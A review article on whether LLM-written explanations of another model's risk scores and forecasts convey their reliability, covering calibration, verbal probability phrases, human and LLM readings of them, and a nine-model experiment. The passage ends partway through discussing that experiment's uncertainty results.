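# Whether LLM-Written Explanations of Another Model's Uncertainty Convey How Reliable Its Outputs Are

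## Upstream confidence, actual reliability and what an explanation must preserve

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now often write the text that accompanies another model's output. For example, an LLM may turn the number from a hospital's risk model into a paragraph for a doctor. LLMs also explain forecasts and draft answers from other LLMs. The *upstream model* produces the output, and the *explaining LLM* describes it. Many upstream models attach a measure of certainty to their outputs, called the *reported confidence*. The *reliability* of a given kind of output is how often it turns out to be right. Readers want to know the reliability, but they see only the explaining LLM's prose, and that LLM usually receives only the reported confidence.

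Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, describe a system of this kind for children with suspected appendicitis. An LLM first reads the clinician's note and fills in a fixed list of variables, such as white-cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. A rule-based check then removes impossible values, such as a body temperature above 42°C. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the remaining values. The LLM then writes a short report around the score, which may contain phrases such as "High risk: consider surgical consultation". Bateni and Abdolali tested the score on 202 patients in Regensburg and 301 in Düsseldorf, but they did not test the report, so their results do not show whether "high risk" matches the score behind it.

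Explaining LLMs receive very different amounts of information. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will die within a year, and prompted GPT-4.1 to answer the doctor's question "How certain is the risk prediction?". Their prompt contains the patient's data, the score, the cut-off for "high risk", and counts of the model's correct and incorrect classifications at cut-offs near the score. The prompt in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), written for a diabetes classifier, contains much less information. It has slots for the prediction and the patient features that influenced it most, but none for a probability or an interval. It still asks for "any relevant caveats or uncertainty if appropriate", so an LLM that follows this instruction has to get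 the uncertainty from somewhere other than the upstream model.

### The forms of reported confidence

The simplest way for a model to express uncertainty is as a single probability. For example, CRASH, a prognostic tool for head injuries, estimates that one hypothetical 54-year-old has a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* and note that most clinical models report only a point estimate like this.

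Some models produce repeated samples instead. One technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same neural network many times, switching off random parts each time, and collects the resulting probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, imitated this by drawing 100 probabilities per case, then pasted the list into the explaining LLM's prompt. If the upstream model is itself an LLM, the samples are its answers to the same question asked repeatedly, and one counts how many agree. These answers can agree and still be wrong. In a toy example from Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, nine of ten name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

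An interval gives a range of plausible values for the probability. For the CRASH patient, the 95% interval runs from 0.477 to 0.693. One general way to get such an interval is bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on many resampled copies of its training data and recording the risk that each refitted model assigns to the same patient. Riley and colleagues did this for a model of death after a heart attack, trained on only 500 people. One patient had a point estimate of 0.24 and an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which spans fairly low to very high risk.

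A conformal prediction set is a set of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The method starts from a score S(x, y) that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x. One computes this score for the known correct answers in a held-out calibration set and finds the value τ that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed, where α is the miss rate one will tolerate. For a new case the set contains every candidate that scores no worse than τ:

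$$C(x) = \{\,y : S(x,y) \le \tau\,\}, \qquad P\big(y_{\text{true}} \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would leave their joint distribution unchanged. A hospital that calibrates on adults and then uses the model on children has no such guarantee. Even when exchangeability holds, the guaranteed rate applies across cases overall, not to each patient. The set also assigns no probabilities to its individual members. If a 90% set contains appendicitis and gastroenteritis, an explaining LLM that writes "probably appendicitis" adds a probability judgment that the upstream model did not report.

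### Likelihood and predictive uncertainty

Two forecasts can both put the chance of an event at 30% and still deserve different explanations. *Likelihood* is the predicted probability that the event occurs. *Predictive uncertainty* is how widely the model's own estimates of that probability spread. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues represent the pair with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its peak m gives the likelihood. A second number k behaves like an amount of past evidence, so that a larger k makes the curve narrower. The usual shape parameters of the distribution follow from these two:

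$$\alpha = m(k-2)+1, \qquad \beta = (1-m)(k-2)+1$$

(This α is unrelated to the miss rate above.) With m = 0.30 and k = 950, about 95% of the curve lies between 0.27 and 0.33. With the same peak and k = 50, it lies between 0.19 and 0.44. For a doctor who treats any patient whose risk exceeds 25%, the narrow forecast settles the decision as far as the model can. In the wide forecast, nearly a fifth of the curve falls below the doctor's threshold, so another test might be worth ordering. An explanation that only calls the event "unlikely" doesn't show the doctor this difference.

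In ordinary language, "uncertain" can refer to either quantity. Riley and colleagues suggest telling a patient with a 0.3 risk of dying within five years that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts 70 will be alive after five years and 30 will not. Even if the 0.3 were exact, nobody would know which group this patient will join. The interval around 0.3 describes a further uncertainty. Riley and colleagues do not think doctors should always tell patients about it, since it can confuse or frighten people. That seems right, but a clinician should decide whether to leave it out, and an LLM's phrasing should not omit it by accident.

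The spread can also move the point estimate. In their prostate cancer example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk is at least 0.05. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, but the mean of his full uncertainty distribution is 0.047, which reverses the decision.

A risk score reported without an interval conveys no uncertainty, and even an interval may omit some sources of it. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) examined QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular disease, in 3.6 million patients. Among patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10%, a model that also accounted for differences between medical practices gave risks mostly between 7.2% and 13.7%. An LLM asked to explain the score cannot recover that range if it is given only "10%".

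### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* when its reported confidence matches its reliability, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. A single patient either has appendicitis or does not, so checking a score of 80% requires counting how many of the patients who received roughly that score have appendicitis.

The counts in the prompt by Yu and colleagues allow such a check. Subtracting the counts at neighbouring cut-offs shows that 335 test patients had scores between 0.09 and 0.11, and that 28 of them (8.4%) died within the year, close to the roughly 10% expected from a calibrated model. In the sample output explaining a score of 0.10, GPT-4.1 called a wrong "low risk" label unlikely, partly because a cut-off of 0.10 would miss only 92 of 1,305 deaths (7.1%). That figure is the share of deaths the classifier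 would miss, not the share of patients like this one who die. The two happen to be close here, but at the cut-off actually in use, 0.24, the classifier misses 365 deaths (28%), while this patient's own risk is unchanged.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts N outputs into B bins by reported confidence and compares, in each bin, the average reported confidence with the frequency at which the outputs proved right:

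$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean reported confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. A value of 0 means the two agree in every bin, and 0.10 means they differ by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and because it uses absolute values, it does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

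A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Bateni and Abdolali's appendicitis model had an AUROC of 0.982 on the Regensburg patients, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with the disease had a 98.2% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Its ECE on the same patients was 0.167. In Düsseldorf, its ranking was much worse (AUROC 0.804) but its ECE was better (0.096). Bateni and Abdolali conclude that the outputs are safer to read as relative risk scores than as absolute probabilities. Rescaling the scores reduced the ECE to 0.039 and 0.026, but they fitted and tested the rescaling on the same patients, so the ECE would probably be higher on new patients.

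### Three places where the reader's estimate can go wrong

Information about reliability passes through three steps before a reader forms a belief, and each step can shift it. *Upstream error* is reported confidence minus reliability. *Wording error* is the probability the explanation's words express, minus reported confidence. *Reading error* is the probability the reader takes from the text, minus the probability the words express. The numbers below are invented, including the value for "very likely", since the range a phrase covers depends on the scale used.

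| Quantity | Invented value | Error added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.70 | |
| Reported confidence | 0.80 | upstream: +0.10 |
| Probability that "very likely" stands for | 0.95 | wording: +0.15 |
| Reader's estimate | 0.85 | reading: −0.10 |

The intermediate terms drop out when one adds the errors up, so the total is simply the reader's estimate minus the reliability:

0.85 − 0.70 = 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.15

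The three steps moved the estimate by 35 points in total, but they partly offset each other, so the reader ends up 15 points too confident. A slightly more cautious reader, who took "very likely" to mean 0.70, would have been exactly right, but only because her own mistake and the two upstream cancelled out.

This makes it risky to fix one error at a time. Suppose the reader subtracts 0.10 from whatever probability the words stand for. Replacing "very likely" with a phrase that stands for 0.80 then brings her estimate to 0.70, which matches the actual reliability. Teaching her to take "very likely" at its full 0.95 instead raises the total error to 0.25. A study that measures only the final estimate cannot show which fix would help, and one that averages signed errors over many cases may find no problem.

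An explanation can also repeat the reported number exactly and still mislead, because it carries over any error in that number. For the appendicitis model, Bateni and Abdolali report an intercept and slope for each hospital that relate the score's log-odds to the log-odds of having the disease. With the standard formula, these imply that a raw score of 0.80 corresponded to a risk of about 0.20 in Regensburg and about 0.66 in Düsseldorf. The sentence "the model puts the risk at 80%" would therefore report the score accurately at both hospitals but greatly overstate the risk in Regensburg. Each curve was fitted to a few hundred patients, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the two groups did differ greatly. In Regensburg, 43% of the test patients had appendicitis, compared with 76% in Düsseldorf.

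Models can also underestimate risk. In a validation of a breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues reproduce, women with an estimated recurrence risk of 0.2 had an actual risk between 0.25 and 0.45. However carefully it phrased its explanation, an LLM would have needed the validation results or a recalibrated score to correct that error. An explanation should therefore preserve the likelihood, the spread, and whatever the developers know about how reliable the estimate is.

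### Explaining another model's confidence and stating one's own

Much of the research on LLMs and uncertainty concerns a related task, in which an LLM answers a question and says how sure it is of its own answer. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured how well the wording of such answers matches the model's confidence. They sampled 20 further answers to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original as the model's confidence. They then compared this with the answer's decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the claim from the text alone. The comparison does not depend on whether the answer was correct, so in the terms used above, the gap combines wording error and reading error but excludes upstream error.

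According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an LLM that states its own certainty converts an internal belief into a hedge or a number, and an observer sees only the resulting text. If the text is too confident, the LLM may have had poor access to its own state, or it may have chosen its words poorly. An LLM that explains another model's uncertainty avoids the first problem when its prompt includes the upstream model's confidence, but it might still choose its words poorly. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that supplying the exact summary values did not improve the match between numbers and words, which suggests that choosing the words is difficult in itself.

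An LLM's stated confidence also seems to reflect, in part, its readiness to stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide whether to release the answer to a user or withhold it. Across four models and two question sets, ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options. This bias need not carry over to an LLM's descriptions of another model's confidence, because the explaining LLM has given no answer of its own to stand by.

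For these reasons, findings about an LLM's own confidence are only indirect evidence about explanations. They are most useful for the step both tasks share, choosing a phrase for a given degree of belief. They apply directly in one case, when the upstream model is an LLM that states its own confidence. That statement is then the reported confidence, so a result like Kumaran's concerns upstream error.

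Deployed systems do not always keep the tasks separate either. The diabetes prompt invites the LLM to use its own medical knowledge. Yu and colleagues' output format has one field for the classifier's label and another for the label "after analysis", where GPT-4.1 may disagree with the classifier. A doctor who reads that such a prediction is "reliable" cannot easily tell whether the word describes the classifier's record or GPT-4.1's opinion of the patient.

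## How language models turn probabilities into words and back

When an explaining LLM receives a confidence of 0.80 and writes "likely", it converts a number into a *verbal probability phrase*. Some developers give the LLM a table that assigns phrases to numbers. Without a table, the LLM chooses phrases according to patterns it learned in training, which nobody can look up. The reader then converts the phrase back into a number, and the phrase conveys the reported confidence only to the extent that this number matches the original.

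### What people take the phrases to mean

People largely agree on the order of these phrases but much less on their values. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists the results of a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which 123 people put a percentage on each of 17 phrases. Some organisations instead fix the meanings in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, assigns a range of probabilities to each term. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asked chapter authors to consider this "calibrated language" from early in their work. GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, reprints the scale. Only "likely" and "unlikely" appear in both the survey and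 the IPCC scale, so the other rows below pair the nearest equivalents.

| Survey phrase | Median and spread, % (Sileo and Moens) | Nearest IPCC term | IPCC range, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 ± 10.9 | virtually certain | 99–100 |
| highly likely | 90 ± 8.4 | very likely | 90–100 |
| likely | 70 ± 11.3 | likely | 66–100 |
| better than even | 60 ± 9.1 | more likely than not | >50–100 |
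| about even | 50 ± 4.9 | about as likely as not | 33–66 |
| unlikely | 20 ± 15.0 | unlikely | 0–33 |
| highly unlikely | 5 ± 17.3 | very unlikely | 0–10 |
| almost no chance | 2 ± 17.0 | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 |

Sileo and Moens do not define the ± figure, so it is safest to use it only to compare phrases. Phrases for low probabilities have wider spreads. Nobody can answer below 0, so a spread of 17 around a median of 2 must come mainly from people who gave much higher numbers. Many clinical risks are low, so explanations of them need the phrases people agree on least.

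The IPCC's ranges overlap by design. A probability of 96% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" (95–100%), so an LLM told to follow the scale needs a further rule, such as choosing the narrowest range that fits. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that human authors were criticised for applying the framework inconsistently in the panel's fifth report.

An official scale also helps only readers who know it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined four earlier sources into a table of the average probabilities people assign to 115 phrases. On average, people read "very likely" as 85%, while the IPCC's range for it starts at 90%. They read "virtually certain" as 95%, while the IPCC's range starts at 99%. If an LLM followed the IPCC scale and described a 95% forecast as "very likely", the average reader would underestimate it by about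 ten points.

The choice of scale also determines how much of an error is attributed to the wording and how much to the reading. Suppose an LLM describes a reported 80% as "likely" and the reader takes the word to mean 70%, the survey median. If the scale sets "likely" at that median, the wording error is −10 points and the reading error is zero. If it sets "likely" at 83%, the middle of the IPCC range, the wording error is +3 and the reading error is −13. The reader's estimate is 10 points too low either way, but researchers using different scales would recommend different fixes.

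Readers differ in the probability they attach to the same phrase. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thinks rain is, in steps of five percentage points. On average across 14 phrases, the most common answer to a phrase made up only 27.6% of responses. A typical person's mean answer for a phrase was about 9 points from the group's mean. So even if an LLM always chose the phrase best suited to the average reader, many readers would still misjudge the intended probability by about 9 points.

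Context also affects what probability people take a phrase to mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and LLMs express doubt, reports that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. Among equally common events, they also read it as a higher probability when the consequences are severe. If an LLM wrote "unlikely" for every 20% risk, patients would therefore estimate a higher probability for a stroke than for an equally common rash.

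### Asking an LLM what a phrase means

Most studies give an LLM a phrase and ask for a number. The broadest comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), tested 19 models on eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from large commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Llama3-8B. Each model rated each phrase ten times on a scale from 0 to 100, without any surrounding sentence. The paper compared these ratings with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had pooled from 20 earlier studies.

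On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people and matched them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was at "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average is a poor guide, though, because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to fifty. Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models inflated negative phrases such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. They found a difference of about 2 points, at the edge of statistical significance, which they call suggestive.

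People don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. The average probabilities they assign to the two words add up to 85% rather than 100%. If one patient hears that death is "unlikely" and another hears that survival is "likely", and both read the words as those samples did, they will infer risks of death 15 points apart. The models' averages add up to about 96%, so an LLM that relied on its own readings would treat the two sentences as nearly equivalent.

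Earlier models did worse, though the studies' methods differ too much to measure the improvement. Sileo and Moens gave GPT-2 short scenes and compared the probabilities it assigned to a fitting phrase and a clearly wrong one. The fitting phrase got the higher probability 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Two years later, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, inserted the 17 phrases from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us". GPT-3.5's probability estimates differed significantly from people's on 11 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the human one for "likely" and 10 points away for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Prompting GPT-4 in Chinese changed its estimates for some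 phrases, moving its median for "we doubt" by 40 points.

Belem and colleagues reported better results for GPT-4. Its average probability for a phrase was 4.6 points from the human average, closer than a typical individual's, and seven of the ten models they tested agreed with the group's answers better than individual people did. The two studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Tang and colleagues asked for the probability that the model itself gave to the event, while Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed. The second question is closer to the task of an explaining LLM, which has to convey another model's estimate.

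Duan and colleagues report a much larger gap. In their comparison, "very likely" has a value of 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o. They inferred the second figure from GPT-4o's accuracy instead of asking it what the phrase means. They had it answer science exam questions using phrases from a list, checked which answers were right, and fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted correctness as well as possible. The 0.355 therefore estimates how reliable GPT-4o's answers containing "very likely" were on those questions. GPT-4o may have used the phrase to express 85% confidence and been overconfident, in which case the gap comes from an error in its confidence rather than in its choice of words.

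The fitted values also look unstable. "Likely" receives exactly 0, which taken literally would mean that answers containing the word were never right, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all receive 0.355. Few examples per phrase, or some rescaling of the values, could produce that pattern. A more reliable finding is that the fitted table predicted which of GPT-4o's answers were right better than the human table did. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human table did worse than chance (AUROC 0.41), while the fitted table reached about 0.6. Auditing tools that use a human table to convert hedges to scores measure what readers will understand, which can differ a good deal from how often the text is right.

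### Choosing a phrase for a number

Most of these experiments test how LLMs turn phrases into probabilities, but an LLM explaining another model's uncertainty has to do the reverse. It could match the human median for every phrase on a list and still write "possible" for every risk between 10% and 90%. In principle, it could choose the phrase whose value, by its own reading, is closest to the reported probability. But it doesn't have to do this when writing a paragraph, and genre conventions, such as how medical reports usually describe a risk, may have more influence on its wording.

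This gap weakens a practical conclusion that Petridis and colleagues draw. Since models read "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do, they argue, a patient told that side effects are "unlikely" will underestimate the risk the model had in mind. The conclusion holds if the LLM chooses words by the same mapping it uses to read them, and a separate experiment of theirs tests that condition. They gave each model a number x and asked for the best word or short phrase. In a separate query they asked the same model which number that phrase represents. Writing f for the step from number to phrase and g for the step back, the error of one trial is

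$$e = |\,x - g(f(x))\,|$$

They drew 30 numbers per model and ran each five times. A model that ignored the input and always ended at 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it uses few phrases. If its phrases correspond to k evenly spaced values, each value sits at the centre of an interval 100/k wide. Numbers in that interval are on average a quarter of its width from the centre, so the average error is 25/k.

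GPT-5.5 used 15 distinct values, so its average error could not be below 1.7 points, and it was 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average error of 6.0 and GPT-4o 7.1. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15.0, and four models, including GPT-5.4-nano (26.8) and Llama3-8B (27.7), did worse than always answering 50. The leading models therefore seem to use roughly the same mapping to write and read these phrases, at least when they answer in a single phrase.

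A model can have a low error in this experiment even if its phrases would mislead human readers. If it called 40% "likely" and then read "likely" as 40%, it would score perfectly, but a person with the survey's median reading of "likely" would overestimate the probability by 30 points. A high error can come from converting the phrase back to a number rather than from choosing the phrase, and Petridis and colleagues trace GPT-5.4-nano's failure mainly to that conversion.

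They also counted how often a model changed its phrase when given the same number again, which measures only its choice of words. GPT-5.4 almost always used the same phrase. Gemma4-8B produced about three different phrases in five attempts, so two patients with identical scores could receive differently worded reports.

Tang and colleagues tested phrase choice by showing GPT-4 twenty measurements, such as heights of specimens, and asking it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would fall in a given interval. It had to choose from three or five phrases. For example, if 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, the proportion was 0.6, so the correct choice from the five phrases was "maybe", which the researchers had assigned to the range from 0.41 to 0.61. GPT-4 did clearly better than random choice but scored well below perfect on most measures. One measure checked that its phrases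 never moved in the wrong direction as the interval widened or narrowed. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on it, but largely because it gave the same answer each time.

GPT-4 had to calculate the proportion before choosing a phrase for it, so a wrong phrase might reflect a counting error. Telling it to compute the probability first brought slightly more of its answers into the correct range. An LLM that is given a finished score to explain doesn't have to count, but it is hard to tell from this experiment how much of GPT-4's difficulty would remain in that case.

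A developer can also fix the phrases in advance instead of letting the LLM choose them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, describes a system that assigns a fixed phrase to each band of confidence scores, with the bands based on a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions. This removes the variation between runs, although readers will still interpret the same phrase differently. The most direct evidence on LLMs that choose their own phrases is the nine-model test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, which the next section describes.

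### When the LLM has its own view of the statement

The number an LLM attaches to a phrase also depends on whether the claim that the phrase qualifies agrees with the model's prior knowledge. Belem and colleagues first used statements that no reader could check, such as that Maria's boss has two pets. They then wrote 60 statements from easy trivia questions, some true, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima, and some false. Whether a statement is true should not affect the number. If Maria believes it is "likely" that another city is the capital of Peru, she is mistaken but as confident as the word indicates.

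The six models that agreed best with people did give the same phrase a lower number when the statement was false, by 7.0 points on average. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" but near 6 points in most models for "uncertain". People showed the same tendency much more weakly. Agreement with the human baseline was lower for checkable statements than for uncheckable ones, by 4.3 points on average among the models and 0.9 among people.

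Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions. Nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by 5.9 points (OLMo 7B) to 17.3 points (Llama3 70B). The main experiment used only each model's most probable answer, so they also tested three OpenAI models using the probabilities of many possible answers. The gaps were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. These checks make it unlikely that the effect is an accident of the question set or the sampling method, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones only on phrases without statements, so it is unknown whether the effect has shrunk.

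The evidence above concerns how models read uncertainty words. Belem and colleagues offer only one illustration of how models write them. They gave ChatGPT two passages of the same form and asked for a headline for each. In one, scientists think it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. In the other, scientists think it "probable" that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, and ChatGPT wrote of a "possible link". This evidence is anecdotal, and ChatGPT was rewriting text that already contained a hedge.

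An explaining LLM could plausibly do something similar when it disagrees with the upstream model. Suppose a risk model gives a child an 80% chance of appendicitis, but the clinician's note describes mild pain that is already fading. An LLM that finds the score implausible might write "possible" where it would have written "likely" for a sicker child with the same score. The shift would probably be smaller than in Belem's experiment, since 80% leaves less room for interpretation than "possible" does. The weaker wording would help the reader when the LLM is right and the score is wrong. But a doctor who assumed the wording reflected only the score might discount the score a second time after reading the same note. To test the hypothesis, one could hold the reported probability fixed, vary whether the note supports or contradicts the score, and compare the phrases the LLM chooses.

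## A controlled test of LLMs describing another model's predictions

In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues published the closest existing test of an LLM's ability to explain another model's uncertainty. They gave nine LLMs lists of probabilities from an imaginary upstream model and asked for two phrases, one for how likely the event was and one for how uncertain the prediction was. They had generated the probabilities themselves, so they knew exactly what each phrase was supposed to describe. Because the events were fictional and no human read the answers, the experiment tested only how well the LLMs put numbers into words, not errors in the upstream predictions or in how readers interpret the phrases.

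### The experiment

Each prediction started as one of the Beta curves from the first section, with a peak m that gives the likelihood and a number k that sets the width, where a larger k makes the curve narrower. The researchers combined ten values of m (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) with ten values of k (50, 150 and so on up to 950), which gave 100 curves. They drew 100 probabilities from each curve and pasted them into the LLM's prompt, which did not include m or k.

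The prompt described a situation, such as a model that predicts catastrophic floods in a region next year. It then told the LLM to choose one phrase from each of two lists and write nothing else. Both lists come from work on risk communication by David Spiegelhalter and colleagues:

| Likelihood, highest first | Uncertainty, most certain first |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | completely certain |
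| very likely | highly certain |
| likely | somewhat certain |
| about as likely as not | somewhat uncertain |
| unlikely | considerably uncertain |
| very unlikely | highly uncertain |
| exceptionally unlikely | completely uncertain |

The other five situations concerned cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller, a bet, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. They differed in stakes and in whether they concerned one person or a whole population. The researchers also varied the wording of the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how often an LLM picks a less probable word. They used ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9 and repeated every prompt ten times. This produced 60,000 answers per model, each containing two phrases.

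Six of the nine models were open and small, with four to eight billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-32B was a larger open model, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4 were commercial. Software restricted the models' output to the listed phrases, and nearly every answer had the right format.

### How the scores work

The first score, *consistency*, measures whether an LLM gives the same answer to the same prompt. It compares every pair among the ten repetitions:

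$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{pairs of answers with the same phrase}}{\text{all pairs of answers}}$$

Ten answers form 45 pairs. If nine answers are "likely" and one is "very likely", 36 pairs agree and the consistency score is 36/45, or 0.80. An LLM that writes "likely" for every forecast gets a perfect score, so consistency means little without a measure of whether the phrases fit the forecasts.

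Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call their measure of fit a calibration score. It has nothing to do with whether predictions come true, so *ordering score* is a clearer name. The idea is that stronger phrases should go to higher numbers. For likelihood, one sorts the 100 forecasts into groups by the phrase the LLM chose, from the weakest phrase to the strongest. One then takes every pair of forecasts from different groups and checks whether the forecast with the stronger phrase also has the higher m. The method comes from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a standard statistical test for trends across ordered groups. If P is the number of such pairs, C the number in the right order and T the number in which both forecasts have the same m, the share of pairs in the right order is C plus half of T, divided by P. The last step multiplies this share by a penalty for using few phrases, where g is the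 number of different phrases the LLM used:

$$\text{ordering score} = \frac{C + T/2}{P} \times \frac{\log g}{\log 7}$$

Suppose an LLM calls forecasts of 0.15 and 0.35 "unlikely" and forecasts of 0.25 and 0.85 "likely". Of the four pairs with different phrases, all but 0.35 and 0.25 are in the right order, so the share is 0.75. Since the LLM used only two phrases, this share is multiplied by a penalty of log 2 / log 7, or 0.36, which lowers the score to 0.27. The uncertainty score is calculated the same way, but with k instead of m, and higher k should get more certain phrases.

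The penalty is justified because, without one, an LLM can do well by repeating a single answer, as GPT-4 did in the test by Tang and colleagues. Under the formula above, an LLM that uses only one phrase scores 0. But the penalty is severe, because even with every pair in the right order, an LLM that uses three phrases cannot score above 0.56, and one that uses four cannot score above 0.71.

The score also does not account for what the phrases mean. An LLM that called a 25% risk "likely" and a 55% risk "very likely" could still order every pair correctly, even though most readers would greatly overestimate the risks.

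### Results

The researchers computed an ordering score for each combination of model, situation, temperature and repetition, then averaged the scores for each model.

| Model | Ordering, likelihood | Ordering, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
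| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It estimated roughly where each list of probabilities was centred and moved up the scale of phrases in clean steps as m rose. DeepSeek-R1-7B was nearly as consistent but had the lowest ordering score, as happens when a model gives much the same answer whatever the forecast. The 95% confidence intervals around the ordering scores extend only 0.01 or 0.02 on either side. They are this narrow because of the huge number of repetitions, and they don't measure how the models would do with other forecasts or prompts.

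To check the likelihood phrases' meaning as well as their order, the researchers compared m with the midpoint of each phrase's range in published scales, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 0.08 on average. With the IPCC midpoints, no choice of phrases could bring the average error on these ten values of m below about 0.06, so GPT-5.4 was close to the best possible. Seven other models had average errors between 0.24 and 0.41. Answering "about as likely as not" every time would have given an error of 0.25, so most or all of those seven would have done at least as well by always giving that answer. At least one of the two Qwen3 models must be among the seven, even though both ordered the forecasts fairly well.

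The paper also reports a signed error, which was negative for all nine models, and interprets this as a tendency to overstate likelihood. It doesn't define the sign, but the interpretation is right only if the error is m minus the phrase's midpoint. On average, then, every model chose phrases that meant higher probabilities than the forecasts, which is a positive wording error. For GPT-5.4 the wording error was only 0.01, too small to matter to a reader.

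The situation described in the prompt affected most models' scores but barely changed GPT-5.4's. The researchers grouped the situations by stakes and by whether they concerned one person or many, and found no consistent pattern. They suggest that LLMs may have learned to speak more cautiously about cancer or floods than about restaurants. That is possible, but the ordering scores can't confirm it, because an LLM could describe every cancer forecast more cautiously and still keep the forecasts in the right order.

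Higher temperatures made most models less consistent and slightly raised their ordering scores. Part of that gain probably comes from the penalty. For example, an LLM might use two phrases in perfect order and score 0.36. If a higher temperature makes it pick a third phrase just once in 100 forecasts, the maximum score rises to 0.56 and the order hardly changes, so its score rises by more than half even though its explanation has barely improved.

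### Why the uncertainty scores are so low

No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and none used all seven phrases. The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whether the listed probabilities were spread widely or narrowly.

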